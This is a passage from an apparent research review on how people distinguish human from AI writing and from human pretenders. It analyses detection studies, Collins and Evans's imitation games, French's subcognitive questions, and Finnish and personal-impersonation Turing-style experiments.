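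Memory researchers face a similar problem. Some have suggested that people draw on different memories when picking out new items than when picking out old ones. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, point out that cautious answering could explain some of the evidence for this.

### Encoding, readout and meta-readout

Zhao and colleagues measured encoding (the information in the text) separately from readout (the judge's use of it). To measure encoding, they scored each answer on 12 features, including length, spelling mistakes, punctuation, repetition and conversational tone. They then fitted a statistical model that used the differences in these scores to predict which answer in a pair was human. It was right for 98.3 per cent of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent of the pairs with GPT-5.

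GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but simple features still gave it away in most pairs. People who were right only 55 or 65 per cent of the time must have missed much of what was there. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the researchers fitted the model to pairs whose authors they knew, while each participant saw one pair and never learned the right answer. The model's success shows that the information exists, not that an untrained reader could be expected to find it. If the model had failed, that would not have shown that the answers were indistinguishable, unless we also assumed that these 12 features would have revealed any difference.

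To measure readout, Zhao and colleagues used a second set of models to predict the judges' choices from the same 12 features. They then compared each feature's weight in these choices with its weight in the encoding model, which told people from AI. An alignment score of 1 means that judges weighted the features in the same proportions as the encoding model, 0 means that there was no relation, and −1 means that the judges' weights were exactly opposite. With GPT-4's answers, people scored 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. With GPT-5's answers, they scored 0.62 and 0.35, respectively. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 under both instructions.

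Human judges' scores may have dropped because they were still looking for signs of an older kind of AI. GPT-4's answers differed from people's mainly in being longer and more repetitive, with fewer spelling mistakes. GPT-5's answers no longer stood out for their length, but they had denser punctuation and, again, fewer spelling mistakes. The judges kept treating length as a sign of AI and made little use of punctuation or mistakes.

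Participants who often used chatbots did better than others against GPT-5 when they were looking for the AI, but not when they were looking for the human. In looking for the AI, they gave more weight to punctuation and spelling mistakes and did not rely on length. This fits the idea that people learn what AI writing looks like but apply that knowledge only when the question brings it to mind. A general attraction to the AI's answer explains the result less well, although frequent users may also differ from others in ways besides their experience of chatbots.

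Meta-readout is a judge's ability to say which features guided their choice. People's explanations of their choices about GPT-4's answers matched their behaviour fairly well. With GPT-5's answers, people asked to find the AI were more accurate than those asked to find the human, but the features they mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices no better than chance. For people asked to find the human, the match was somewhat better than chance. Since each person made only one choice, these results compare a group's average explanation with its average behaviour, and can't show how well any individual understood their own judgement.

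GPT-5 was a much better judge than people but described its method less accurately than they did. It usually named features that affected its choices, but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it called detail and an analytical tone signs of AI, but treated them as signs of a human when choosing. An AI judge's verdicts may therefore be more reliable than its explanations of them.

### Which side carries the mark

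People looking for the AI may have done better because AI writing carries the marks and human writing is recognisable only by lacking them. Looking for the AI would then be like looking for the circle with the line. GPT-4's repetition and GPT-5's punctuation fit this explanation, because the AI's answers had more of both.

Spelling mistakes do not fit this explanation. People made more of them than either model did, so mistakes were a mark of the human answers. If a mark were always easier to use than its absence, mistakes should have helped those who were looking for the human. But people did worse at finding the human answer, even though mistakes were among the most informative features in the GPT-5 experiment. Perhaps they overlooked the mistakes, or didn't think of them as evidence that a person had written the answer.

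Readers who know AI writing well look for marks of both AI and human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), such readers mentioned stock patterns like "not only ... but also" and tidy, optimistic endings as signs of AI, as well as things that AI text tends to lack, such as slang, contractions and small errors. Other readers often mistake a mark of one for a mark of the other. According to *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), people cite grammar, fluency and formality to support either verdict. The Czech readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found the AI text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Some readers in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) called a human translation "flat" and "mechanical"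 and took it for the machine's.

The terms "presence" and "absence" can also be made to fit almost any result. A text with few spelling mistakes can be described as having polish, and one with an informal tone as lacking formality. If researchers decide which side is positive only after seeing which is easier to find, no result can contradict the rule that positive marks are easier to find. Treisman and Souther did use search times to work out which side of a difference the visual system registers, but they first tested the method on a case where they had plainly added a line to a circle. Mazor and colleagues decided in advance which member of each pair had the extra feature, so they could discover that their theory was wrong.

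A conversation experiment could avoid the problem in the same way, by counting something as a mark only if an editor can delete it without replacing it. Spelling mistakes and repeated sentences would qualify, but formality and length would not. The experimenters could then edit the texts before showing them to new judges. If judges find people by their mistakes, correcting them in the human answers should make those answers harder to find, especially for judges who are looking for the human. If judges find AI by its repetition, cutting the repetition should reduce the advantage of looking for the AI.

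It is uncertain how far these results apply to conversation tests, because Zhao and colleagues' judges read single answers and could not reply. The people who wrote answers also had no reason to prove that they were human, and the prompts for each answer did not ask the models to imitate people. A pretender in a Turing test can add spelling mistakes on purpose, as the bots in *Human or Not?* did, which removes one of the marks that separated GPT-5's answers from people's. But a judge who can ask questions can learn more from a missing trait than a reader can. If the resident only waits for a stranger to mention the flood, silence may mean nothing, since many locals would never bring it up. Almost every local should have something to say when asked what the flood did to the high street, so a stranger who has no answer to that question is much less likely to be local.

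## Imitation games in which people pretend to belong to another group

A resident who asks about the flood is testing for knowledge people pick up by living among others who talk about it. Harry Collins, the sociologist who took the test on gravitational-wave physics, and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans turned this kind of questioning into a research method called the Imitation Game. In the game, a judge questions a fellow member of their own group and an outsider posing as one, side by side, and has to say which is which.

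Collins and Evans use the imitation game to study how well one group of people understands another, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could think. Their judges write their own questions, usually six to eight, and say how sure they are and why. The sociologists who run the game don't need to know the group well themselves, because the players supply that knowledge. In *The Imitation Game and the nature of mixed methods*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017) call the players "proxy researchers".

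### Talking about a practice without doing it

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the practical work of a field, such as building a gravitational-wave detector. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk as a community's members do without being able to do what they do. Both depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from one another but cannot write down as rules. Reading is no substitute for learning it from other people. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* points out that specialists ignore some journal papers that an outsider could not tell from the rest.

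In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) argues that someone who has only talked with practitioners can learn to judge practical questions as well as they do. That person still couldn't do the work, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. His main argument is based on the division of labour. In a large physics project, for example, each specialist has only one or two practical skills and has to understand everybody else's work through conversation. An outsider who learns to talk with all of them therefore lacks only the one or two practical skills that any given specialist has.

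*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) shows how demanding interactional expertise is by reprinting an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. LIGO's detectors were to have four-kilometre arms, and the team had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough, because the extra length alone would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the large detectors would need, and whether some noise might depend on that. Barish agreed that it might, though he dismissed such noise as technical rather than fundamental. Collins had never built a detector or done calculations for one, but he had raised a point that Barish had to concede.

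Collins and Evans also make a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that uses language alone. Their example is someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth, but who comes to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player does by talking with tennis players. They did not really believe the hypothesis, and in 2007 they began testing blind people to find out where it failed. They were surprised when it held up. They have since qualified it, because some conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops.

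### Blindness, colour-blindness and perfect pitch

The experiments have two conditions, which Collins and Evans named after the results they expected. For blindness, the identify condition has a blind judge, a blind holder and a sighted pretender. The chance condition has a sighted judge, a sighted holder and a blind pretender. Collins and Evans expected blind judges to be able to identify the pretender, because most sighted people spend little time talking with blind people. They expected sighted judges to do no better than chance, because blind people have talked with sighted people all their lives.

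Collins and Evans began their imitation games in 2004 with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. They published these games with two colleagues in 2006. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins says that colour-blind people proved indistinguishable from people who see colours normally. In later games on blindness, according to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, the pass rate was 86 per cent for blind people posing as sighted and 13 per cent for sighted people posing as blind.

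The 86 per cent figure is hard to interpret, but it probably includes games in which the judge could not decide. A judge who guesses between two players is wrong half the time, so 86 per cent of judges would have chosen the wrong player only if blind people talked about seeing more convincingly than sighted people do.

The experiments were also small, and *Studies of Expertise and Experience* gives no counts for them. Small samples are a particular problem in the chance condition, where the theory predicts that judges will fail, because a small experiment can easily miss an ability that judges have. Suppose sighted judges can pick out the sighted player 68 per cent of the time. In ten games, they would need at least nine correct answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5 per cent level, and they would get them only about one time in eight. The low pass rate of sighted pretenders is therefore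 better evidence than the high pass rate of blind ones.

Research that involves no pretending also suggests that people can learn a lot about sight from talk. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes how Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

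### Why minorities have the advantage

Collins and Evans attribute the results to exposure. Members of a minority hear the majority talk every day, while most members of the majority seldom hear the minority.

The choice of traits helps to test this explanation, because blind and colour-blind people lack a common ability, while people with perfect pitch have a rare one. If exposure explains who passes, people with perfect pitch should pass as ordinary listeners more easily than ordinary listeners pass as having perfect pitch. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* implies that they did, but gives no figures. That result would not simply show that hiding an ability is easier than faking one, because sighted people would then find it easy to pass as blind, and they do not.

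Men and women are a different case, because they are about equally numerous and talk to each other constantly. In the late 1980s, Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at catching men who posed as women. Collins and Evans now think men and women are probably both quite good at imitating each other, which would make any difference hard to measure. In later, better-designed games, judges of both sexes caught pretenders more often than they would have by guessing.

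In South Africa, white people understood black people much better than black people understood white people. In the United States, according to Collins, people have argued that black people understand white people better. Collins suggests that changing power relations may explain the difference. Exposure could explain both cases, though, because white people are a small minority in South Africa, as black people are in the United States. The South African result mainly challenges the idea that less powerful groups always understand more powerful ones better.

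The relative size of the groups can't fully explain how well people pretend. *Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) reports that in early trials at Cardiff, straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christians, though in both cases the pretenders presumably came from the larger group. Perhaps the students had more gay friends than churchgoing ones, or had learned more about gay life from films and television.

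The European Research Council funded a larger programme from 2011 to 2016, with about 200 games in each of several countries. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game*, one early aim was to find out how many games researchers need to run in one place to get much the same result when they repeat them there. In *Evaluating the imitation game as a method for comparative research*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021) describe running games about religion in several European countries and repeating them there about 12 months later. They expected non-Christians to pass as Christians more easily in strongly Christian countries, where everybody comes across Christian beliefs and practices, than in secular ones.

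The researchers conclude that the results fit what surveys had led them to expect and that the replication succeeded, despite some anomalies. They also argue that statistics alone cannot settle whether a social experiment has been repeated successfully. That may be true, but it leaves part of the decision to the researchers' judgement, and here they were judging their own method.

### When a group has little in common

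Outsiders can also pass because they have little to learn. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, suggest using the game to find out whether a set of people is a group. If outsiders find it hard to pass, the members must have a language of their own. On this view, parents are a group but people with brown hair are not.

Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, distinguish active groups from latent ones, whose members share few markers. People who go to the same church every week, for example, have services, hymns and quarrels to talk about. People whose only connection with the church is that their parents had them baptised may have no more to say about it than anyone else, so an outsider could pass as one of them without having learned anything. It therefore matters whom the experimenters recruit.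 Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020) chose 20 active Christians and 19 nonreligious people in Finland for *Exploring Groupness*, their study of how people tell members from outsiders.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists before he tried to pass as one. Nine physicists compared his answers with those of a real physicist. Seven could not tell which were his, and the other two thought he was the real one.

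According to Collins and Evans, nobody in the test could ask mathematical questions or personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance.

The ban on mathematics is the most controversial of these. Collins and Evans defended it in their book *Rethinking Expertise* by arguing that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many of them do not need it at all. *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, reports that an experimental gravitational-wave physicist called mathematics central to his work. The reviewer adds that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who can pass the test, because general experience of doing physics counts for more than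 knowing what the specialists talk about. This objection challenges the further claim that fluency is enough for sound technical judgement, which the test did not examine, but it does not cast doubt on Collins's fluency.

The result is also weak evidence about sociologists or physicists in general, because every judge compared Collins with the same physicist. Careless answers from that physicist would have affected every verdict. The Loebner contests had a similar weakness.

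In Collins and Evans's view, a person can have interactional expertise without passing. They think most people with some of it would fail a real test, and they recommend a thought experiment instead. In it, researchers who claim to understand a field ask themselves which technical questions they could not answer, and whether those gaps undermine what they say about it.

### Thirty-two accounts of crossing a street

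In Collins and Evans's games with blind and sighted people, judges never had to identify real members of the other group. Arsal and colleagues asked every judge to identify real members of both groups, one account at a time.

They obtained the accounts from eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people who seldom met anyone blind. Each participant imagined walking up to a junction with traffic lights and crossing, and described their thoughts aloud. Participants did this once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group, to convince an imaginary listener in a blindfold. This produced 32 accounts, eight of each kind.

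One blind participant described lining up with a guide dog at the kerb and waving a hand forward to signal to drivers that they were about to cross. When pretending to be sighted, the same participant described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver turning right. A sighted participant pretending to be blind mentioned listening to the traffic and the beeping crossing signal, details that most sighted people could think of.

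The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists (who teach blind people to get around) and 136 other sighted people. Each judged all 32 accounts. They had to say whether the speaker was really blind or pretending to be in 16 of the accounts, and whether the speaker was really sighted or pretending to be in the other 16.

The d' values in the table are from Arsal and colleagues. The other columns were calculated for this report from the estimates in their statistical model, and describe a typical judge reading a typical account.

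| Judges | Status in question | d' | c | Genuine accounts accepted (%) | Pretended accounts rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | Blind | 0.94 | −0.48 | 83 | 50 |
| Mobility specialists | Blind | 0.68 | −0.25 | 72 | 54 |
| Other sighted people | Blind | 0.44 | −0.28 | 69 | 48 |
| Blind people | Sighted | 0.24 | −0.32 | 67 | 42 |
| Mobility specialists | Sighted | 0.40 | −0.23 | 67 | 49 |
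| Other sighted people | Sighted | 0.67 | −0.24 | 72 | 54 |

In every row, judges recognised genuine accounts more often than they rejected pretended ones. For all groups and both tasks together, d' was 0.56 and c was −0.30, which implies that judges accepted about 72 per cent of genuine accounts and rejected about 49 per cent of pretended ones. With the same ability but no bias towards either answer, they would have judged about 61 per cent of each kind correctly. Judges said "genuine" about 61 per cent of the time, a little more often than judges in lie-detection experiments say "true". Their rejections would have been right slightly more often than their acceptances, about 64 per cent of the time compared with 59 per cent.

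Judges leaned toward "genuine" about equally strongly in the two conditions, so they did not just prefer to call people blind, or sighted. But "yes" always meant "genuine", so a habit of saying yes would have looked the same as a habit of believing people. Asking half of the judges whether the speaker was pretending would have distinguished the two habits.

Blind judges were much better than sighted non-specialists at telling blind people from pretenders, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. The sighted mobility specialists scored in between but were not reliably better than the non-specialists. With only 39 specialists, though, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

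The results support only part of Collins and Evans's prediction. Blind judges caught sighted pretenders, but sighted judges also caught blind ones, which should not be possible under the theory. Averaged over the three groups of judges, d' was 0.69 when the status was blindness and 0.44 when it was sightedness. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. Even among judges who had the status themselves, the only ones Collins and Evans counted, the values are 0.94 and 0.67. In a side-by-side test, these judges should pick the genuine speaker about 75 and 68 per cent of the time, a much smaller difference than that between the pass rates of 13 and 86 per cent.

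One possible reason is that the judges could not ask questions. Arsal and colleagues suggest another, based on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that people cannot understand an activity they cannot do. People blind from birth have never crossed a street by sight, while sighted people can at least close their eyes. This might explain why the blind pretenders failed, but it also suggests that sighted people should be better pretenders, and if anything they were worse.

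### Length, age and the judges' reasons

The genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words, and the imitations averaged 184. A judge who knew nothing about blindness might have reached a d' of about 1.5, more than any group achieved, by calling the longer accounts genuine. Length may therefore explain why even sighted judges with no special knowledge did better than chance at this task. It cannot easily explain why blind judges did better still, because everyone judged the same accounts. It also does not explain how sighted judges caught blind pretenders, whose accounts were nearly as long as the genuine sighted ones (77 and 85 words). Length is also partly a sign of real knowledge, because the speakers could talk for as long as they liked and blind people had more to say about crossing a street without sight.

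Age is harder to rule out as an explanation. The blind speakers were 47 years old on average, and the sighted speakers, nearly all of them students, were 27. The blind judges had an average age of 56, the mobility specialists 45 and the other sighted judges 21. Each group may therefore have been better at recognising people who talked like their own generation. The mobility specialists' results fit this explanation. They were sighted, like the younger judges, but their d' for sightedness was lower (0.40 against 0.67), and like the blind judges they did better with blindness. Their work with blind people could also explain why they did better with blindness, but it should not have made them worse at recognising sighted people. The experiment would have to match speakers and judges by age to settle the question.

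Arsal and colleagues also analysed the reasons judges gave for 3,576 of their correct verdicts. When blind judges correctly accepted a blind speaker, they used more words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", than when they correctly rejected a sighted pretender. Sighted judges showed the same pattern when they judged sightedness. Similarly, Mazor and colleagues found that people are less confident when they report that something is absent.

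Blind judges also used more comparison words when they accepted blind speakers than when they rejected pretenders, presumably because they were comparing the accounts with their own experience. However, this part of the study was exploratory. The researchers chose 14 of the 92 features that their software could measure, reported two of them in detail, and analysed only correct verdicts.

### The judge's share in a pass

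All the judges read the same eight accounts by blind people who were pretending to be sighted. Sighted judges could tell these from genuine accounts, with a d' of 0.67, while blind judges had a d' of only 0.24. An experimenter who used blind judges might have concluded that the pretenders passed, and one who used sighted judges that they failed. Whether a pretender passes therefore depends on what the judge knows as well as on what the pretender knows. Collins and Evans have good reason to take their judges from the group that the pretender claims to belong to, and the same precaution makes sense when the pretender is a machine.

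Such a failure is also easy to overstate. The confidence interval for blind judges' d' on sightedness runs from −0.08 to 0.57. Arsal and colleagues conclude that these judges were at chance because the interval includes zero, but the judges' true ability could be as high as the average for all judges in the experiment. The data show that blind judges were worse at this task than at recognising blindness, but not that they had no ability.

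A pass is even weaker evidence of how the pretender learned to talk that way. Collins and Evans admit that this makes the strong interactional hypothesis hard to test. A failure counts against it only if the pretender had every opportunity to learn from the group's talk, and a pass supports it only if the pretender learned from nothing else. The blind speakers' difficulties with street crossing don't refute the hypothesis, because nobody measured how much they had talked with sighted people about crossing streets.

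Experimenters can check whether their judges and questions are good enough by including some pretenders who have had hardly any contact with the group. If the judges accept these people too, either the judges are poor or the group has little in common to talk about. If the judges catch these people but accept a pretender who has spent years with the group, that experience probably made the difference. Collins and Evans tested several people besides Collins as gravitational-wave physicists, and those people's results matter as much as Collins's own answers for interpreting his pass.

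## Whether local knowledge exposes a machine

Blind people who pass as sighted have listened to sighted people all their lives, whereas a machine has not lived among people. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but he argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do.

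### Questions that only a life could answer

French compares the Turing test to one invented by two philosophers on a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. They certify that a thing can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bats and helicopters fail, and gulls from other islands might fail too. French thinks the Turing test is just as parochial. He assumes that the judge and the human candidate share a culture and that the machine has to pose as a member of that culture, so passing confirms something like being a local.

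To catch the machine, the judge asks what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, the judge might ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as a name for a glamorous film star. No dictionary lists the word, but English speakers associate it with "cuddly", "snugly" and the Ugly Duckling, so they find it a good name for the bear and a bad one for the star. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to ordinary people and averages their ratings. The candidate whose ratings come closer to the average is almost certainly the human. Questions about ordinary words also work, such as "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) goes further and argues that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person could pass.

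In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney tried some of these questions on a program that had no experience of anything. It used a search engine to count how often words appeared near each other on 350 million web pages. "Flugly" scored 10 for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film and 1 for an actress, the same order as French's. As musical instruments, coconut shells scored 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. Some of the evidence was thin. The search engine could look only for words beginning with "Flu", and its single hit for the actress was a milk advertisement containing the word "Fluid". But Turney's main point, which didn't depend on these details, was that a program can learn from text much of what people learn by living, because people write about their lives.

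French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on other questions, and it did badly. It rated lawyers slightly higher as kangaroos than as slimeballs, whereas 26 American students put slimeballs near the top. It chose John as the best name for both a father and a mother. French and Labiouse added that a judge could still expose a better program by trying every question on it in advance and keeping only those it did not answer like a person. The program would avoid exposure only if it answered them all like a person.

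Language models have since learned far more from text than Turney's program could. In Jones and Bergen's split-screen games, questions about human experiences or the weather were among the least effective, probably because the models had read so much about both. This result counts against French's forecast for ordinary conversation, but it does not test his ideal judge, because none of these interrogators had polled a hundred people or rehearsed against the machine. Interrogators were most often right when they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Nonsense words are the closest thing in these games to "Flugly", but few interrogators used them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

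### San Diego students and online workers

Jones and Bergen's data also allow a rough test of local knowledge, because the students all attended the same university. They were harder to fool than the online workers. The table shows how often each group chose the machine as the human in the five-minute games.

| Machine | Students (%) | Online workers (%) | Students' lead in d' (own calculation) |
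|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 0.27 |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 0.56 |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 0.79 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 0.43 |

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have relied on common ground, meaning knowledge that people share and expect each other to have. A student could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. UC San Diego's statement about the research gives the same explanation, qualified with "possibly".

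The students' lead seems to come more from greater attentiveness, or some other general advantage, than from local knowledge. If local knowledge were the main reason, their lead should be largest against fluent machines, which handle general questions well, and small against ELIZA, which mostly turns statements back into questions and can be caught without knowing the campus. But their lead against ELIZA falls in the middle of the range and is larger than their lead against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

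The ELIZA result is not decisive. In a side-by-side test, local knowledge also helps a judge recognise the real student, whichever machine the student is paired with. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could easily be chance, since ELIZA fooled students in 11 of 60 games and online workers in 20 of 73. Only the two differences for LLaMa are too large to dismiss as chance.

The interrogators' questions provide better evidence. Students asked more logic and maths questions, while online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get witnesses to say something taboo. When Jones and Bergen compared games in which the two groups had used the same strategy, students did better with all but one. Their lead was largest for logic, maths and current events, none of which requires knowing the campus.

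The experimenters had also given the machines some of the knowledge that participants shared. The prompts for the student games included the current psychology courses, and those for the online games included the workers' pay. A student who asked about this term's lectures was therefore asking about something covered in the machine's prompt. The prompts may not have covered everyday topics such as lunch, but GPT-4.5 with a persona still beat real students in more than two thirds of games.

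The groups also differed in age. The students were 21 years old on average and the online workers 39, though age did not predict accuracy consistently within the groups. Course credit may also motivate people differently from money. A study could isolate local knowledge by having students from another university question the same San Diego witnesses. If knowing the campus helps, those students should do worse than the San Diego students, especially in games where someone asks about the campus.

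### A machine that speaks Finnish

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen preregistered a prediction that judges in Finland would identify the machine more often than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* gives their reasons. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they should know how it writes. In earlier imitation games, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

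Thirty-six people completed the test online in May 2026, each judging one game while answering questions in another. Judges sent each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers together. They then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict. They could ask anything and had no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

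To create the machine's persona, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt. The resulting prompt described a relaxed Finn aged 18 to 35 who used everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, forgot details, and avoided lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a clue and may have helped the machine.

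Sociologists who run imitation games score them with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

Verdicts with the lowest confidence rating count as undecided. The ratio runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and guessing gives about 0. If nobody is undecided, it equals twice the share of right verdicts, minus one. The San Diego students scored 0.63 against ELIZA and −0.38 against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Undecided verdicts pull the ratio towards 0, so a value near 0 can mean either that judges were wrong as often as right or that most were undecided.

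The Finnish judges usually reached a definite verdict. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The number right minus the number wrong, divided by the total, was therefore 1/36, or 0.03. For the 178 verdicts on single questions, the same ratio was −0.02. The prediction failed, and the machine passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

That standard was easy to meet, however, because the machine passed as long as the ratio did not differ significantly from 0. With so few games, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. If Finnish judges could pick out the person two times in three, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than 40% of the time. The researchers also did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch one. The result is good evidence that Finnish does not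 make the machine obvious, but it can't show whether Finnish is harder for a machine than English, since nobody ran the same model in both languages.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. Segersven and Henttonen sorted them into five strategies:

| What the judge relied on | Questions | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
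| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Excluding the verdicts based on language raises the overall ratio from −0.02 to about 0.13. The judges could therefore tell people from the machine slightly better than the total suggests, but their most popular opening strategy offset their success with the others. The two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the 178 classifications, so the smaller differences between strategies deserve little weight.

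Colloquial Finnish misled judges most. Sixteen of them cited it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate the mistake with a judge who asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge wrongly took the second answer to be the human's because it left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

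The same strategy has been the most accurate for detecting human outsiders. People normally learn a group's casual speech by spending years with the group, so clumsy speech suggests an outsider. A language model can learn casual speech from text without that contact, and this one was prompted to write casually. Real Finns answering questions for a university study may have written more carefully than they talk.

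### Posing as one particular friend

Local knowledge can be as narrow as what friends know about one person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, invented the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with a friend and with somebody posing as that friend, and must tell them apart. For up to ten minutes, the three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules bar questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because the answers would immediately show which one is the friend.

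Ten groups of three friends first played without a machine. Judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), which can't be distinguished from guessing with so few rounds. Judges were wrong every time in the closest group, but the only two groups in which they were right every time were also close. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that friendship helps both the judge and the impostor, since both know how their friend talks.

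They then built a machine to impersonate Wellyanto, the lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is no longer available. For each reply, the machine searched 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. It also had his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends served as judges or rival impostors without knowing that a machine was involved. Judges took the machine for Wellyanto in 7 of the 10 rounds in which it competed with a friend. They chose the real Wellyanto in 13 of the 20 rounds in which he competed with the machine. Chance could explain either result, and in the second case Wellyanto had to play two games at once.

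Again, style was a poor guide. Five of the seven judges who chose the machine over the real man said they had relied on how he wrote. Other judges noticed that the machine overdid his habits, with too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" three times. One judge chose correctly on better evidence, because the real Wellyanto mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The machine received the same exchange but did not take up the subject. Another judge was puzzled when the machine brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum. Looking it up didn't help, because the judge didn't know whether Wellyanto had ever been to New York.

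Every judge in these games knew the target, so the results can't show how much acquaintance helps. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, that compared judges who knew the target with strangers. Machines imitating a particular person did much better with strangers than with people who knew that person. Acquaintance therefore seems to help a judge, although the Personal Imitation Game banned private questions, which are the most obvious way to use it.

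### What makes a local question useful

A useful local question needs an answer that the judge knows, that most other people with the status also know, and that a pretender can't find. The New Orleans trip meets all three conditions. The judge didn't know the answer about the Temple of Dendur, and a pretender could find the San Diego course list because the experimenters had put it in the prompt.

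The second and third properties matter differently for confirming a trait than for ruling it out. Suppose the resident who vets strangers for the town's online group considers three questions. The percentages are invented, and "pretenders" means machines that can search the web.

| Question | Locals who answer correctly | Pretenders who answer correctly | A right answer is | No right answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
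| What did the flood do to the high street? | 95% | 60% | 1.6 times likelier from a local | 8 times likelier from a pretender |
| What did everyone call the man who ran the chip shop? | 30% | 1% | 30 times likelier from a local | 1.4 times likelier from a pretender |
| In what year did the town hall open? | 10% | 95% | 9.5 times likelier from a pretender | 18 times likelier from a local |

The flood question is good for ruling people out, but a right answer proves little because newspapers covered the flood. The chip shop question is good for confirming that someone is local, since hardly any outsider could know the nickname, but most locals have forgotten it or never heard it. A resident who asks only one kind of question will therefore seem skilled at either rejecting outsiders or recognising locals, depending on which kind they chose.

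Several confirming questions together can also rule people out. If the resident asks five like the one about the chip shop, 83 per cent of locals will get at least one right, compared with 5 per cent of pretenders. A pretender is therefore nearly six times as likely as a local to get none right. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which they are not if all five nicknames appear in the same online memoir.

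The town hall question reverses the usual reasoning by treating a correct answer as evidence of a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had some success with this idea, and verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. But a machine can easily feign ignorance, as the Finnish prompt encouraged ChatGPT to do. A local historian who answers correctly could also be mistaken for a machine, just as some judges in the first Loebner contest mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast for one because she knew the plays so well.

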